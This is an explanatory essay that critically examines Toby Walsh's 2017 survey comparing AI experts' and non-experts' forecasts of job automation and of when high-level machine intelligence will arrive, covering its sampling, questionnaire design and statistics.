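# Toby Walsh's survey of expert and public forecasts about AI and automation

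## What the survey set out to test

Toby Walsh is a British computer scientist at UNSW Sydney who works mainly on automated reasoning. Between 20 January and 5 February 2017, he surveyed 301 researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics and 548 readers of an article on the news and comment website The Conversation. He asked them which jobs machines would take over and when machines would match people at most kinds of work. On average, the roboticists expected machines to take over 29 of the 70 occupations on his list within two decades, while the AI researchers expected 31 and the readers 36.5. The researchers expected the chance of machines matching people at most professions to reach 50% in the 2060s, more than twenty years later than the readers did.

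Walsh released these results in June 2017 as a preprint, *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*. He submitted it that September to the *International Journal of Automation and Computing*, which published it online in June 2018 and in print that October. The journal version has the same title and main figures, and adds a discussion of the jobs on which experts and readers disagreed most.

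Walsh's survey is a form of expert elicitation, which means collecting experts' judgements by a set procedure, usually as probabilities or dates. People use this method when an event has not happened yet and past data are little help in predicting it. Walsh took his list of jobs from one well-known study and his question about dates from another. This let him compare his respondents' answers with figures that were already widely circulated, but it also meant that his survey inherited the weaknesses of both studies.

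### The 70 occupations

The list of jobs came from Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist, and Michael Osborne, a machine learning researcher, both at Oxford. *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of computerisation, and newspapers repeated the figure for years. Frey and Osborne (2017) later published the study in the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*. Walsh notes that similar analyses gave 40% for Australia, 69% for India and 77% for China.

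The 47% rests on judgments about only 70 occupations. Frey and Osborne took the descriptions from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database of the tasks and skills in each occupation, and chose the 70 occupations they felt most confident about. With a group of machine learning researchers, and drawing on a workshop at Oxford's engineering department, they read each description and gave the occupation a 1 if they thought it automatable and a 0 if not. Thirty-seven got a 1, including cashiers, taxi drivers, loan officers and technical writers. The other 33 included surgeons, clergy, plumbers and waiters.

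These 70 formed the training set, meaning the worked examples from which a program learns a rule that it can then apply to new cases. The program was a classifier, and it saw each occupation as nine O\*NET scores. The scores stood for what Frey and Osborne took to be the remaining obstacles to automation: perception and manipulation (finger dexterity, for instance), creativity, and social intelligence such as negotiation and care. From the 70 sets of scores and their labels the classifier estimated a smooth function *f*, which is high where jobs with similar scores had mostly received a 1. It then turned *f* into a probability:

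$$P(\text{automatable}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-f}}$$

An *f* of zero gives a probability of one half, and a large positive *f* gives a probability close to 1. Frey and Osborne applied this to 702 occupations and counted every job above 0.7 as high risk. Those jobs accounted for 47% of US employment. Another 19% of employment was in jobs between 0.3 and 0.7, and 33% was in jobs below 0.3.

How well did the classifier reproduce the labels it had learned from? Walsh reports a precision of 94%, a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 94%, without giving the counts. They can be recovered from American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence* (2019), in which the Washington think tank lists the label and the probability for each of the 70 jobs. With the cut-off at 0.7, the list sorts like this:

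| | Classifier: high risk | Classifier: not high risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People labelled it 1 | 30 | 7 | 37 |
| People labelled it 0 | 2 | 31 | 33 |
| Total | 32 | 38 | 70 |

Precision is the share of the classifier's high-risk jobs that people had labelled 1 (30 out of 32). Sensitivity is the share of the jobs labelled 1 that the classifier rated high-risk (30 out of 37). Specificity is the share of the jobs labelled 0 that the classifier left out of the high-risk group (31 out of 33).

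The numbers measure how well the classifier agrees with the opinions it learned from. In a harder test, Frey and Osborne trained it on a random half of the 70 jobs, tested it on the other half, and repeated this a hundred times. They measured the chance that a randomly picked job labelled 1 gets a higher probability than a randomly picked job labelled 0. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1, and their classifier averaged 0.894. So the labels do follow a pattern in the nine scores, but this kind of test can't show whether the labels are right. If the people in the room shared a mistaken view of what it takes to drive a bus, the classifier would learn that mistake too.

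Frey and Osborne knew that the labels were fallible, so they treated them as noisy measurements and hoped that the classifier would smooth out the errors. This is why waiters, labelled 0, ended up with a probability of 0.94, and surveyors, labelled 1, with only 0.38. They also argued that labelling only the clearest cases reduced the risk of bias. American Action Forum objected that it does not, since a small group can agree and be wrong together. That objection seems correct, and Walsh's survey was meant to address it. He gave the same 70 jobs to several hundred people and looked at how many they would label as at risk, leaving aside whether nine scores are enough to extrapolate from 70 jobs to 702. If the cases were as clear as the Oxford group had thought, much larger groups of experts should also have labelled about 37 of the jobs as at risk.

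Walsh describes the Oxford labels as judgements about whether an occupation was at risk of automation *in the next two decades*, and that is what he asked his own respondents. But the question that Frey and Osborne report has no date in it. They asked whether a job's tasks could be specified well enough, given plenty of data, for state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment to do them. They gave an occupation a 1 only if they considered all of its tasks automatable, though they allowed for some simplification of the work. They introduce a time span later, with the 47% figure, and describe it only as "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". In a follow-up quoted by American Action Forum, they wrote that their study "wasn't even a prediction" and did not address the pace of automation.

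Someone could answer yes to Frey and Osborne's question and no to Walsh's, or the reverse. They might think that existing equipment could do all of a taxi driver's tasks, which is a yes to Frey and Osborne, but answer no to Walsh because they doubt that taxi firms would have replaced their drivers by 2037, given the cost, the law or passengers' dislike of the idea. Someone who thinks that no existing robot could do a plumber's work, but that one built in 2035 could, would answer no to Frey and Osborne and yes to Walsh. So when Walsh's experts name fewer than 37 occupations, they are not necessarily disagreeing with Frey and Osborne. Comparing the experts with the readers is safer, since both groups answered Walsh's question.

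The all-or-nothing label also affects the estimate. Three economists working for the OECD, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn, kept much of Frey and Osborne's method but looked at the tasks within jobs, and their figure for the United States was 9%, according to American Action Forum. Walsh kept the yes-or-no form, which he needed to compare his answers with the original labels.

### The date of high-level machine intelligence

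Walsh based his question about dates on the work of two philosophers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported a survey from 2012 and 2013 about high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI. Walsh used their definition, under which a computer has HLMI if it can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Müller and Bostrom coined the term because they expected phrases like "human-level" to put some researchers off, and "artificial general intelligence" to link the questionnaire with one camp. They later admitted that the definition is ambiguous, since "most professions" could mean most of the entries on a list of professions, or the professions in which most people work.

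Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and to give the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist. Respondents could pick any year up to 5000 or tick "never". Of 549 people invited, 170 answered. Their median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

The 170 came from four rather different places, and Müller and Bostrom give the medians for each:

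| Group | Answered | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

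Walsh's objection concerned the second row. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the part of the field in which researchers try to build general-purpose intelligence directly. In 2017, most AI researchers worked on programs for narrow tasks such as playing Go or reading mammograms. People who have staked their careers on general intelligence may well be inclined to expect it soon, and they were also the keenest to reply. They supplied 72 of the 170 answers, while only 29 came from the most cited authors in AI.

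The table partly supports him. The AGI group's median date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2040, eight to ten years earlier than every other group's, and the group gave 42% of all the answers, so it heavily influenced the overall figure. Müller and Bostrom themselves remarked that this group looked biased. But the most cited authors' median was 2050, only ten years later, and for a 90% chance their median was only five years later than the AGI group's. The Greek association had the earliest median for a 10% chance. The mix of respondents might account for a decade or so in the 50% figure, but probably not much more.

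In the 90% column, 28 people, about one in six, ticked "never", and Müller and Bostrom left those answers out of their averages. If they had counted "never" as later than any date, the median would have moved from around the 71st of the 142 dated replies to around the 85th, giving a date later than 2075. They did say outright that their aim was to "gauge the perception" among experts, not to obtain well-founded predictions.

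Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, had suspected before Walsh that earlier surveys sampled the wrong people. In March 2016 he had the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) send a one-question poll to 193 of its Fellows, who are chosen for their long record in the field. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019), the poll asked when "we will achieve Superintelligence", using Bostrom's definition of an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Of the 80 Fellows who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never.

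Etzioni read this as a rebuttal of Bostrom. The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell disagreed. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), they pointed out that more than half of Müller and Bostrom's respondents had already said it would take more than 25 years to reach even a 50% chance of HLMI. Superintelligence is a higher bar than HLMI, so anyone who believed the earlier survey should have expected most Fellows to tick "more than 25 years". Russell had ticked that answer himself and was still worried about the risks.

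The four options were too broad to show more than that the median date was over 25 years away. A Fellow who expected superintelligence just after mid-century and one who thought it centuries off would both have answered "More than 25 years". The question also named no probability, so "when do you think" could mean the year in which the odds pass one half or the year by which a person feels nearly sure. Walsh observed that the two surveys' results look similar if Etzioni's question is matched to Müller and Bostrom's 90% level, but he thought the wording too ambiguous and the options too coarse to support much of a conclusion. For his own survey, he returned to the three probabilities and to HLMI.

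### Walsh's two conjectures

Walsh first expected that experts in AI and robotics who were not focused on AGI would be more cautious than Müller and Bostrom's respondents, and so give later dates for HLMI. But deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, had advanced considerably in the four years between the two surveys. Walsh noted that this progress might lead people to expect HLMI sooner than people surveyed in 2012 or 2013 did. Because the two effects would move the dates in opposite directions, the conjecture was easier to support than to refute. Later dates would support it despite the progress, while earlier dates could mean either that he was wrong about the specialists or that everyone's expectations had changed.

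His other conjecture was that people who expect HLMI later would also name fewer occupations as at risk, which linked the two halves of the questionnaire. This nearly follows by logic for people who expect HLMI early. A machine that can do most professions can presumably do most of a varied list of 70, so a respondent who thinks HLMI is likely well before 2037 should mark more than half the list, unless they expect employers to adopt it slowly. The logic is much weaker for people who expect HLMI late, because someone could expect it in 2100 and still believe that specialised machines will replace file clerks, cashiers and meter readers within twenty years.

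Walsh wrote that the experts' caution about jobs "can be explained by" their later dates for HLMI. A correlation between the two answers would fit that explanation, but it would fit equally well if some people are more sceptical about technology in general and so both mark fewer jobs as at risk and pick later dates.

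## Choosing whom to ask and what to ask them

### The researchers

Walsh wanted people who knew the field but had no particular stake in general intelligence, so he approached authors from two broad AI conferences: the 2011 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) and the 2015 conference of the AAAI, the association whose Fellows Etzioni had polled. Two hundred completed the survey. For robotics, he approached Fellows of the Robotics and Automation Society, part of the engineering association IEEE, and authors from its 2016 conference, ICRA, and 101 replied.

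A paper at a selective conference is a reasonable sign of expertise that anyone can check. Walsh gives selectivity as his reason for choosing these conferences but does not explain why he used those years. By January 2017 the IJCAI list was more than five years old, and it predated the 2012 image-recognition results that persuaded much of the field to adopt deep learning. Many researchers who joined AI after that published mainly at machine learning conferences, which Walsh did not use. If those newcomers expected faster progress than their colleagues, his dates are later than the field as a whole would have given. Comparing the 2011 authors with the 2015 authors might have given some indication of this, but Walsh reports the two groups together.

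He also leaves out how many people he invited. He quotes response rates for his predecessors, 31% for Müller and Bostrom and 41% for Etzioni, but gives none of his own. The rate matters because people who answer can differ from people who don't. Suppose a share *r* of those invited reply and mark *m*₁ occupations on average, while the others would have marked *m*₀. The survey's average is then off by

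$$(1 - r)(m_1 - m_0)$$

If the response rate, *r*, were 31% and the researchers who did not reply would have marked five more occupations on average than those who did, the error would be 0.69 × (−5), or about three and a half occupations too few. By comparison, the gap between the AI researchers and the readers was 5.4 occupations. Those who replied and those who did not may not have differed in this way, but without *r* nobody can calculate how much such a difference would have affected the result.

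*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports another survey of AI researchers from the same period and defines its population as "all researchers who published" at chosen venues. Defining the population this way lets an organiser count the non-respondents and compare them with respondents by seniority, country or subfield. Walsh could have done the same, since conference author lists are public.

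Walsh sent questionnaires to roboticists "till we had at least 100 replies", a sentence that appears in the preprint but not in the journal version. Stopping at a set number of replies is less harmful than stopping when the results look good, because it does not depend on what people answered. But it favours people who reply quickly and those near the top of the mailing list. Walsh does not say how many of the 101 roboticists were Fellows, who are mostly senior, and how many were conference authors, who include many doctoral students. If the two groups think differently, the roboticists' average of 29 depends on the unknown proportion of each.

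### The readers

Walsh recruited the non-experts through an article he wrote for The Conversation about Libratus, a program that was beating four professional poker players. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, reposted it in full. Walsh began with the games that people had already lost to machines, from backgammon in 1979 to Go in 2016, and went on to tasks such as reading mammograms and transcribing Chinese. He then asked whether computers would eventually take over all jobs, cited the 47% figure, and explained that it came from a small set of hand-labelled jobs. He invited readers to help make a better prediction by filling in his survey, and said they could nominate a charity to receive a donation. Directly after this invitation, he wrote that some jobs were clearly under threat already, and named taxi drivers (one of the 70 occupations), truck drivers, radiographers and poker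 professionals.

This was a cheap way to find several hundred people willing to judge 70 jobs, and the donation gave them no reason to prefer one answer to another. The article is more of a problem, because people who choose to read about a machine beating poker professionals, and then volunteer for a survey about jobs, may be more impressed by AI than their neighbours. They had also just read a list of AI's victories. Walsh mentions no such introduction for the researchers, so the article may explain part of any difference between the experts' and non-experts' answers. It contained some cautions (poker with more players was still too hard, and technology would also create jobs), but most of it pointed towards faster automation. Walsh could have measured the article's effect by sending a random half of the readers to the questionnaire from a page without it.

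Walsh appealed to the "wisdom of the crowd", the idea that the average of many guesses can be better than most of the individual ones. This works when people's errors are largely independent, so that they cancel out. If everyone has just read the same article, it can push all their guesses the same way, and asking more of its readers won't correct the shared error.

Very little is known about who these 548 people were. Walsh reports that 36% of The Conversation's readers were in Australia and 29% in the United States, 85% had a degree, 59% were under 44, and 40% had an income of $100,000 or more. These figures describe the site's readership, but AI Impacts' *Walsh 2017 survey* presents them as facts about the respondents. None of the eight questions Walsh describes was about age, work or knowledge of AI. He thought it "reasonable to suppose" that most of the readers were not experts, and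 he was probably right. If a few were, their answers would have narrowed the gap between the groups, so their presence would not undermine his finding that the groups differed.

Calling the readers "the public" is harder to defend. Walsh does so in his graphs and conclusions, and the trade press followed him. CIO's *Public fear of AI job disruption outstrips expert opinion* attributed the difference to how much people know about AI, under the subheading "More knowledge, less fear". Knowledge is one possible reason, but the readers also differed from the researchers in how Walsh found them and in what they had just read.

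### Seventy yes-or-no questions

The questionnaire had seven pages, each with ten occupations, and a final question about HLMI. Walsh put the five occupations that Frey and Osborne's classifier ranked most at risk on the first page, together with the five it ranked least at risk. The next page had the next five from each end, and so on towards the middle. The order within each page was random, and each occupation had a link to a description of the work and the skills involved.

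Anyone can work out the pages from the ranked appendix to *The Future of Employment*. The last column below shows how many occupations on each page Frey and Osborne had themselves labelled 1, for automatable.

| Page | Examples from the high-risk end | Examples from the low-risk end | Labelled 1, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Insurance underwriters, loan officers | Surgeons, clergy | 5 |
| 2 | Cashiers, file clerks | Nurses, chief executives | 5 |
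| 3 | Paralegals, waiters | Lawyers, fashion designers | 4 |
| 4 | Taxi drivers, accountants | Electrical engineers, childcare workers | 5 |
| 5 | Technical writers, parking attendants | Physicists, hairdressers | 5 |
| 6 | Meter readers, fast-food cooks | Plumbers, judges | 6 |
| 7 | Dishwashers, bus drivers | Economists, market research analysts | 7 |

Walsh wanted the early pages to be easy so that people would not give up, and would have had some practice by the time they reached the difficult jobs. On the first page, the classifier's probabilities are all either below 0.01 or at least 0.98, while on the last they range from 0.43 to 0.77. This order is sensible for a long, unpaid questionnaire, but he did not try any other, so we can't tell how many people it kept from giving up.

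The layout may also have influenced how many jobs respondents marked. Someone who sees five obvious candidates for automation and five obvious exceptions on page after page may come to expect five on every page, or 35 out of 70. The averages for all three groups, from 29 to 36.5, are not far from that. The groups did differ, so the layout can't have fully determined their answers, but it could have moved them all towards 35 and made the differences look smaller than they were. Frey and Osborne had marked seven of the ten jobs on the last page, so if many respondents marked exactly five there, and on most other pages too, that would be a strong sign that the even split had influenced them. A better test would give some respondents the 70 jobs in a fully random order.

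Readers who gave up early cause a different problem. A reader who stopped after page four had judged the 40 clearest cases and none of the 30 harder ones, and never reached the question about HLMI. If the organiser treats the blanks as "not at risk", that reader's count of at-risk jobs is too low. If the organiser leaves the reader out, the results describe only people patient enough to finish. Walsh's table of job counts includes 473 of the 548 readers, and he does not explain why it leaves out the other 75.

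The yes-or-no format let people get through 70 jobs quickly, but it recorded no probabilities, so the number of jobs a person marked may not match the number they expected to be automated. A respondent who gave every job a 45% chance of automation would expect about 31 of the 70 to be automated, but would mark none if they marked only jobs with a chance above 50%. At 55%, they would expect about 38 to be automated and mark all 70. Real people don't give every job the same chance, but a small difference in belief can still change a borderline job from a no to a yes.

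People may also differ in how likely automation must be before they mark a job. Walsh does not reproduce the exact wording of his questions, and in the paper he switches between jobs "at risk" and jobs "likely to be automated". In ordinary speech, a house can be at risk of flooding even when a flood is quite unlikely. If the readers marked a job when they saw a 30% chance of automation and the researchers only at 50%, the readers would mark more jobs even if both groups gave each job the same chance. Asking some respondents for percentages on a handful of jobs would have shown whether the groups differed in their forecasts or only in their thresholds.

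Walsh also did not specify what would count as "automated". Taxi driving might count as automated when driverless cars carry paying passengers in one city, when they provide half of all rides, or when hardly any drivers are left. These could be decades apart, and they could come at different times in Australia and the United States. Respondents had to pick a meaning without knowing what the others had picked, so their forecasts may differ partly because they interpreted the word differently, not because they disagreed about the technology.

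### The eight date options

For each of the three probabilities of HLMI, respondents chose from 2025, 2030, 2040, 2050, 2075, 2100, after 2100 and never. Choosing from this list was quicker than naming any year, as Müller and Bostrom's respondents did, and the list was much finer than Etzioni's four options. It also let sceptics answer "never" instead of inventing a date.

The options are close together early on and far apart later. A person who expects even odds by 2060 has to choose between 2050 and 2075, and Walsh does not say whether 2075 means "by 2075" or "around 2075". The option "after 2100" lumps 2110 together with 2500, the same fault as in Etzioni's "more than 25 years". The list may also influence the answers, because people who have never thought about the question may assume that the organiser put the plausible answers in the middle, which here means 2050 and 2075. The researchers'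 medians for a 50% chance, 2061 and 2065, fall between those two. That could be a coincidence, and the readers' median of 2039 shows that the list did not draw everyone to the centre. Walsh could have tested for this effect by giving some respondents a list that ran to 2300, or a blank space.

Walsh asked about HLMI just after respondents had judged 70 occupations, and this order matters for his second conjecture, that people who expect HLMI later would also mark fewer jobs as at risk. Someone who had marked 45 occupations as at risk might well have felt that a late date for HLMI would look inconsistent, and chosen an earlier one. If so, the questionnaire itself produced part of the link that Walsh found between the two answers. He could have tested for this by asking a random half of the respondents about HLMI first and checking whether the link was weaker in that half.

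### How formal expert elicitation differs

Health agencies often have to decide about a new treatment before long-term data exist, and they have developed stricter ways of asking experts. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) compares five such procedures for ISPOR, a professional society for health economics. All five specify in advance how the organisers will ask the questions and combine the answers. Walsh's survey is expert elicitation in the broad sense, but it lacks most of the safeguards in these protocols.

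All five protocols recommend asking for upper and lower bounds before a best guess, because people who begin with a single figure tend to stay too close to it. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, ask for the lowest plausible probability of an event, then the highest, then the best guess. An expert asked about taxi drivers might answer 10%, 70% and 30%, where Walsh's form would have recorded only a "no". His HLMI question is better because its three dates give some idea of a person's uncertainty.

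That question is close to what Soares and colleagues call a variable interval method, in which the organiser names the probabilities and the expert supplies the values. In a fixed interval method, the organiser names the ranges and the expert supplies the probabilities, such as the chance that HLMI will exist by 2050. Soares and colleagues think the fixed method may be more intuitive for people with little statistical training, and advise against the variable method when there is no time to train them. Walsh's respondents received no training, and the choice between the two wordings has since proved to shift AI forecasts by decades.

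The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") also gives experts a chance to change their minds. They answer in private, see how their answers compare with the others', discuss the differences with a facilitator, and then answer again in private. The organisers average the second set of answers. The discussion is meant to bring out evidence and clear up differences in how people have read the question, and it need not end in agreement. A group discussing taxi drivers would probably have noticed within minutes that its members meant different things by "automated". Walsh's readers received background information before they answered any questions, but Hemming and colleagues suggest withholding it until after the first round because experts may anchor on it.

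Another of the five procedures, Cooke's classical method, tests the experts themselves. The organisers mix in seed questions, to which they know the answers and the experts do not. In one study that Soares and colleagues describe, experts forecast rates of antibiotic resistance, and ten seed questions asked about the same rates in past periods. Experts score well if their ranges contain the truth about as often as they should and are narrow enough to be useful. The scores become weights *w*, which add up to 1, and the group's probability is the weighted average of the individual ones:

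$$P = \sum_i w_i\, p_i$$

If one expert puts the chance of an event at 20% and another at 60%, equal weights give 40%. If the first has earned a weight of 0.8 and the second 0.2, the result is 28%. Walsh in effect gave everyone in a group the same weight. He could have written seed questions about past changes in employment, but good ones for HLMI are hard to write, because skill at judging the last five years of AI may not carry over to the next fifty. Soares and colleagues also caution that such weights can favour experts who are well informed but biased.

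Formal protocols for eliciting expert judgment take a lot of time. Hemming and colleagues allow two weeks to four months for preparation and another two to six weeks for a single group to answer at most 20 to 30 questions, or no more than 15 to 20 a day in face-to-face sessions. Walsh asked 849 people about 70 occupations and three dates in just over two weeks, which no facilitator could have done. His approach is better for showing how opinion varies across a field, while the formal protocols aim at the best estimate a small group can produce. Protocols that push for consensus can also make a group look more certain than its members are.

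None of the five helps much with choosing experts. Soares and colleagues write that very little is known about what makes a good expert, apart from having few conflicts of interest. Hemming and colleagues cite earlier conservation research in which nobody could tell beforehand which experts would be reliable, and diverse groups gave better judgements. Walsh's experts had diverse technical specialities, but he recruited all of them for their work on AI or robotics. Whether a firm replaces its cashiers also depends on wages, customers and the law, and a paper at an AI conference is not evidence of expertise in those subjects.

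## Calculating and reading the results

### How many occupations each group marked

All three groups thought that machines threatened a large part of the list, and the readers marked the most. Walsh gives these figures for the number of occupations, out of 70, that each person marked as at risk of automation:

| Group | People | Mean | Median | Standard deviation | 95% confidence interval for the mean |
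|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics experts | 101 | 29.0 | 29 | 10.1 | 27.0 to 31.0 |
| AI experts | 200 | 31.1 | 33 | 10.8 | 29.6 to 32.6 |
| Non-experts | 473 | 36.5 | 37 | 10.9 | 35.6 to 37.5 |

The standard deviation measures how far individual answers typically lie from their group's mean. It is above ten occupations in every group, so people in the same group disagreed a good deal. The confidence interval measures how uncertain the mean itself is, given the number of people who answered. For the AI experts the calculation is

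$$31.1 \pm 1.96 \times \frac{10.8}{\sqrt{200}} = 31.1 \pm 1.5$$

which gives 29.6 to 32.6. Walsh has this interval in his text, but his table puts the lower end at 29.9. That must be a slip, because an interval of this kind reaches equally far on both sides of the mean.

The 75 readers missing from the last row may have given up partway, since Walsh writes that the experts "completed" the survey but mentions only "responses" from the readers. Leaving out these readers can't have created the gap between readers and experts. Even if none of the 75 had marked any occupations, the mean for all 548 readers would be 473 × 36.5 / 548, or 31.5, still slightly above the AI experts' mean. If they had marked 31 each, the readers' mean would fall only to 35.7.

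### The size of the gap

Walsh calls the differences between the readers and each expert group "extremely significant statistically", with p values below 0.0001. A p value is the probability of finding a difference at least this large if the two populations had the same mean. A tiny p value is good evidence that some difference exists, but it doesn't measure how big the difference is, because it also depends on how many people answered. If Walsh had asked only 20 AI experts and 20 readers and found the same means and standard deviations, the p value would have been about 0.12, and he would have had to report no significant difference.

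The effect size does not depend on the number of people in this way. It is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread of individual answers. For the readers and the AI experts it is

$$\frac{36.5 - 31.1}{10.9} \approx 0.5$$

and for the readers and the robotics experts it is about 0.7. Researchers often call effects of this size medium. If the answers in each group roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader would mark more occupations than a randomly chosen AI expert about 64% of the time, and more than a randomly chosen roboticist about 69% of the time. Some three in ten AI experts would mark more occupations than the average reader. So the groups do differ on average, but knowing that someone publishes at AI conferences is a poor guide to how many jobs that person will mark.

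The two expert groups differed by 2.1 occupations, with a p value of 0.096. Walsh correctly reports that this difference is not significant at the 5% level, but a non-significant result does not show that the two groups agree. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.4 to 4.6 occupations. The data are therefore compatible with no difference, and with one nearly as large as the 5.4-occupation difference between the AI experts and the readers.

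The two expert groups are further apart in their medians than in their means. The medians are 29 for the roboticists, 33 for the AI experts and 37 for the readers, so the AI experts are exactly halfway between the other two groups. The AI experts' mean is lower than their median, probably because a minority of them marked very few jobs.

### When the groups expected HLMI

The groups were further apart on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). These are the median years in which they put its probability at 10%, 50% and 90%:

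| Group | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics experts | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| AI experts | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Non-experts | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

The readers gave earlier dates than the experts at every probability level, by seven to nine years for a 10% chance and by more than two decades for a 50% chance. They also seem to have been surer of their dates, since their median dates for a 10% and a 90% chance are 34 years apart, compared with 74 years for the AI experts.

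As Walsh had conjectured, his experts gave later dates than Müller and Bostrom's respondents. The AI experts' median for a 50% chance was 21 years later than the earlier survey's median of 2040, and 11 years later than the median of the most cited AI authors in that survey. This supports the conjecture well, given the progress in deep learning between the two surveys. The readers' 10% and 50% medians were much closer to Müller and Bostrom's. Comparing the 90% medians is less fair because Müller and Bostrom left out everyone who answered "never", while Walsh kept them at the far end of his curves, which makes his medians later.

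### Getting a year from eight options

No respondent could have answered 2061 or 2065, because neither year was on the list. Walsh calculated an interpolated median, which is an estimate of the date by which half the answers have accumulated. If *a* and *b* are the two options on either side of the halfway point, and *F* is the share of people who chose a given option or an earlier one, then

$$\text{median} = a + (b - a) \times \frac{0.5 - F(a)}{F(b) - F(a)}$$

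If 40 out of 100 researchers chose 2050 or earlier and 65 chose 2075 or earlier, then 25 chose 2075. The halfway point is 10 researchers past the first 40, so the median is 10/25 of the way from 2050 to 2075, which is 2060.

This calculation treats the 25 people who chose 2075 as if their real dates were spread evenly over the 25 years before it. If most of them had a year close to 2075 in mind, the true median would be later. If four of those 25 had chosen 2050 instead, the median would fall to 2057, so the four-year gap between the AI experts' and roboticists' medians could come from a handful of answers. Walsh gives no confidence intervals for any of the HLMI medians.

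The 90% medians for the experts have a more serious problem. Both 2109 and 2118 are later than 2100, the last year on the list, and the next option was "after 2100". To interpolate between 2100 and "after 2100", someone has to decide which year the second option stands for, and Walsh does not state what he chose. The choice matters a great deal. Suppose that 45 out of 100 people chose 2100 or earlier, 25 chose "after 2100" and 30 chose "never". The median is then a fifth of the way through the "after 2100" group:

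| Year assumed for "after 2100" | Resulting median |
|---|---|
| 2150 | 2110 |
| 2200 | 2120 |
| 2500 | 2180 |

The same answers can give any of these medians. The experts' replies do establish that their median for a 90% chance is after 2100. The answers support only a gap of more than 40 years between the experts' median and the readers', although Walsh writes that the readers' median was "around half a century earlier" and CIO repeated the exact years.

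### The occupations they disagreed about most

In the journal version, Walsh combined the two expert groups and looked for the occupations on which they and the readers differed most. He gives exact percentages for four:

| Occupation | Experts who marked it | Non-experts who marked it | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economist | 12% | 39% | 27 |
| Electrical engineer | 6% | 33% | 27 |
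| Civil engineer | 6% | 30% | 24 |
| Technical writer | 31% | 54% | 23 |

He adds that the gap was around 20 points for four occupations in O\*NET, the database from which the job list came: law clerks; lawyers; market research analysts and marketing specialists; and physicians and surgeons. Together the eight occupations make up 11% of the list but account for about 1.8 of the 6.1 occupations (30%) that separate the average reader from the average expert. Most of the eight require a degree.

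Even on the occupations where readers and experts differed most, the majority of each group usually gave the same answer. Most readers and most experts left economists and both kinds of engineer unmarked. The only exception was technical writers, whom most readers marked and most experts did not.

Walsh sided with the experts on all four jobs. He found it ironic that economists came top, since they had often given the loudest warnings about technological unemployment. Frey and Osborne had labelled economists as not automatable, but their classifier gave the job a 43% probability of automation, which he thought too high. For electrical engineers, he judged from the tasks that O\*NET lists that machines might take over technical drawing but not the design of instruments or the coordination of manufacturing. He expected the same of civil engineering. He disagreed with Frey and Osborne about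 technical writers, whom they had labelled automatable and their classifier had given a probability of 89%. He argued that programs could write short news reports but were a long way from writing long, detailed technical documents. He published this in 2018, before the large language models of the 2020s.

He also cited US government forecasts that employment in these occupations would grow over the next decade, by 5–9% for economists and electrical engineers and by 10–14% for technical writers and civil engineers. These forecasts are weak evidence about automation. The number of economists can rise while software takes over much of their work, if demand for economic analysis rises faster. Employment can also fall for reasons unrelated to automation.

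Walsh points out that the readers' median of 37 equals the number of occupations that Frey and Osborne labelled automatable, but the totals could match even if the lists were very different. Two people who each mark 37 of the 70 occupations could have as few as four in common, and would have about 20 in common on average if they marked at random. The published percentages show that many readers departed from the Oxford labels in both directions. More than a third marked economists and a third marked electrical engineers, both of which Frey and Osborne had labelled not automatable, while 46% did not mark technical writers, which they had labelled automatable. Walsh does not publish a job-by-job comparison of the readers' answers with the Oxford labels, which would be needed to measure how closely they agreed.

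### Whether later dates explain the experts' caution

Walsh plotted the average number of occupations people marked against the year they chose for a 50% chance of HLMI. People who chose later years marked fewer occupations. He concluded that the experts' later dates can explain their caution about jobs.

The graph does not separate experts from readers, and a trend of this kind can appear even when the two answers are unrelated within each group. For example, suppose every expert marked 30 occupations and every reader marked 37, whatever date they gave for HLMI. If 20 experts and 80 readers chose 2040, they would have marked 35.6 occupations on average. If 80 experts and 20 readers chose 2100, their average would be 31.4, and the graph would slope downwards.

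A fairer test would compare experts and readers who gave the same date. If later dates explain the experts' caution, an expert and a reader who both chose 2050 should mark about the same number of occupations as at risk. If the expert still marks five or six fewer, something else must explain the gap, such as how the two groups understood "at risk". Walsh had the answers needed for this test but does not report it.

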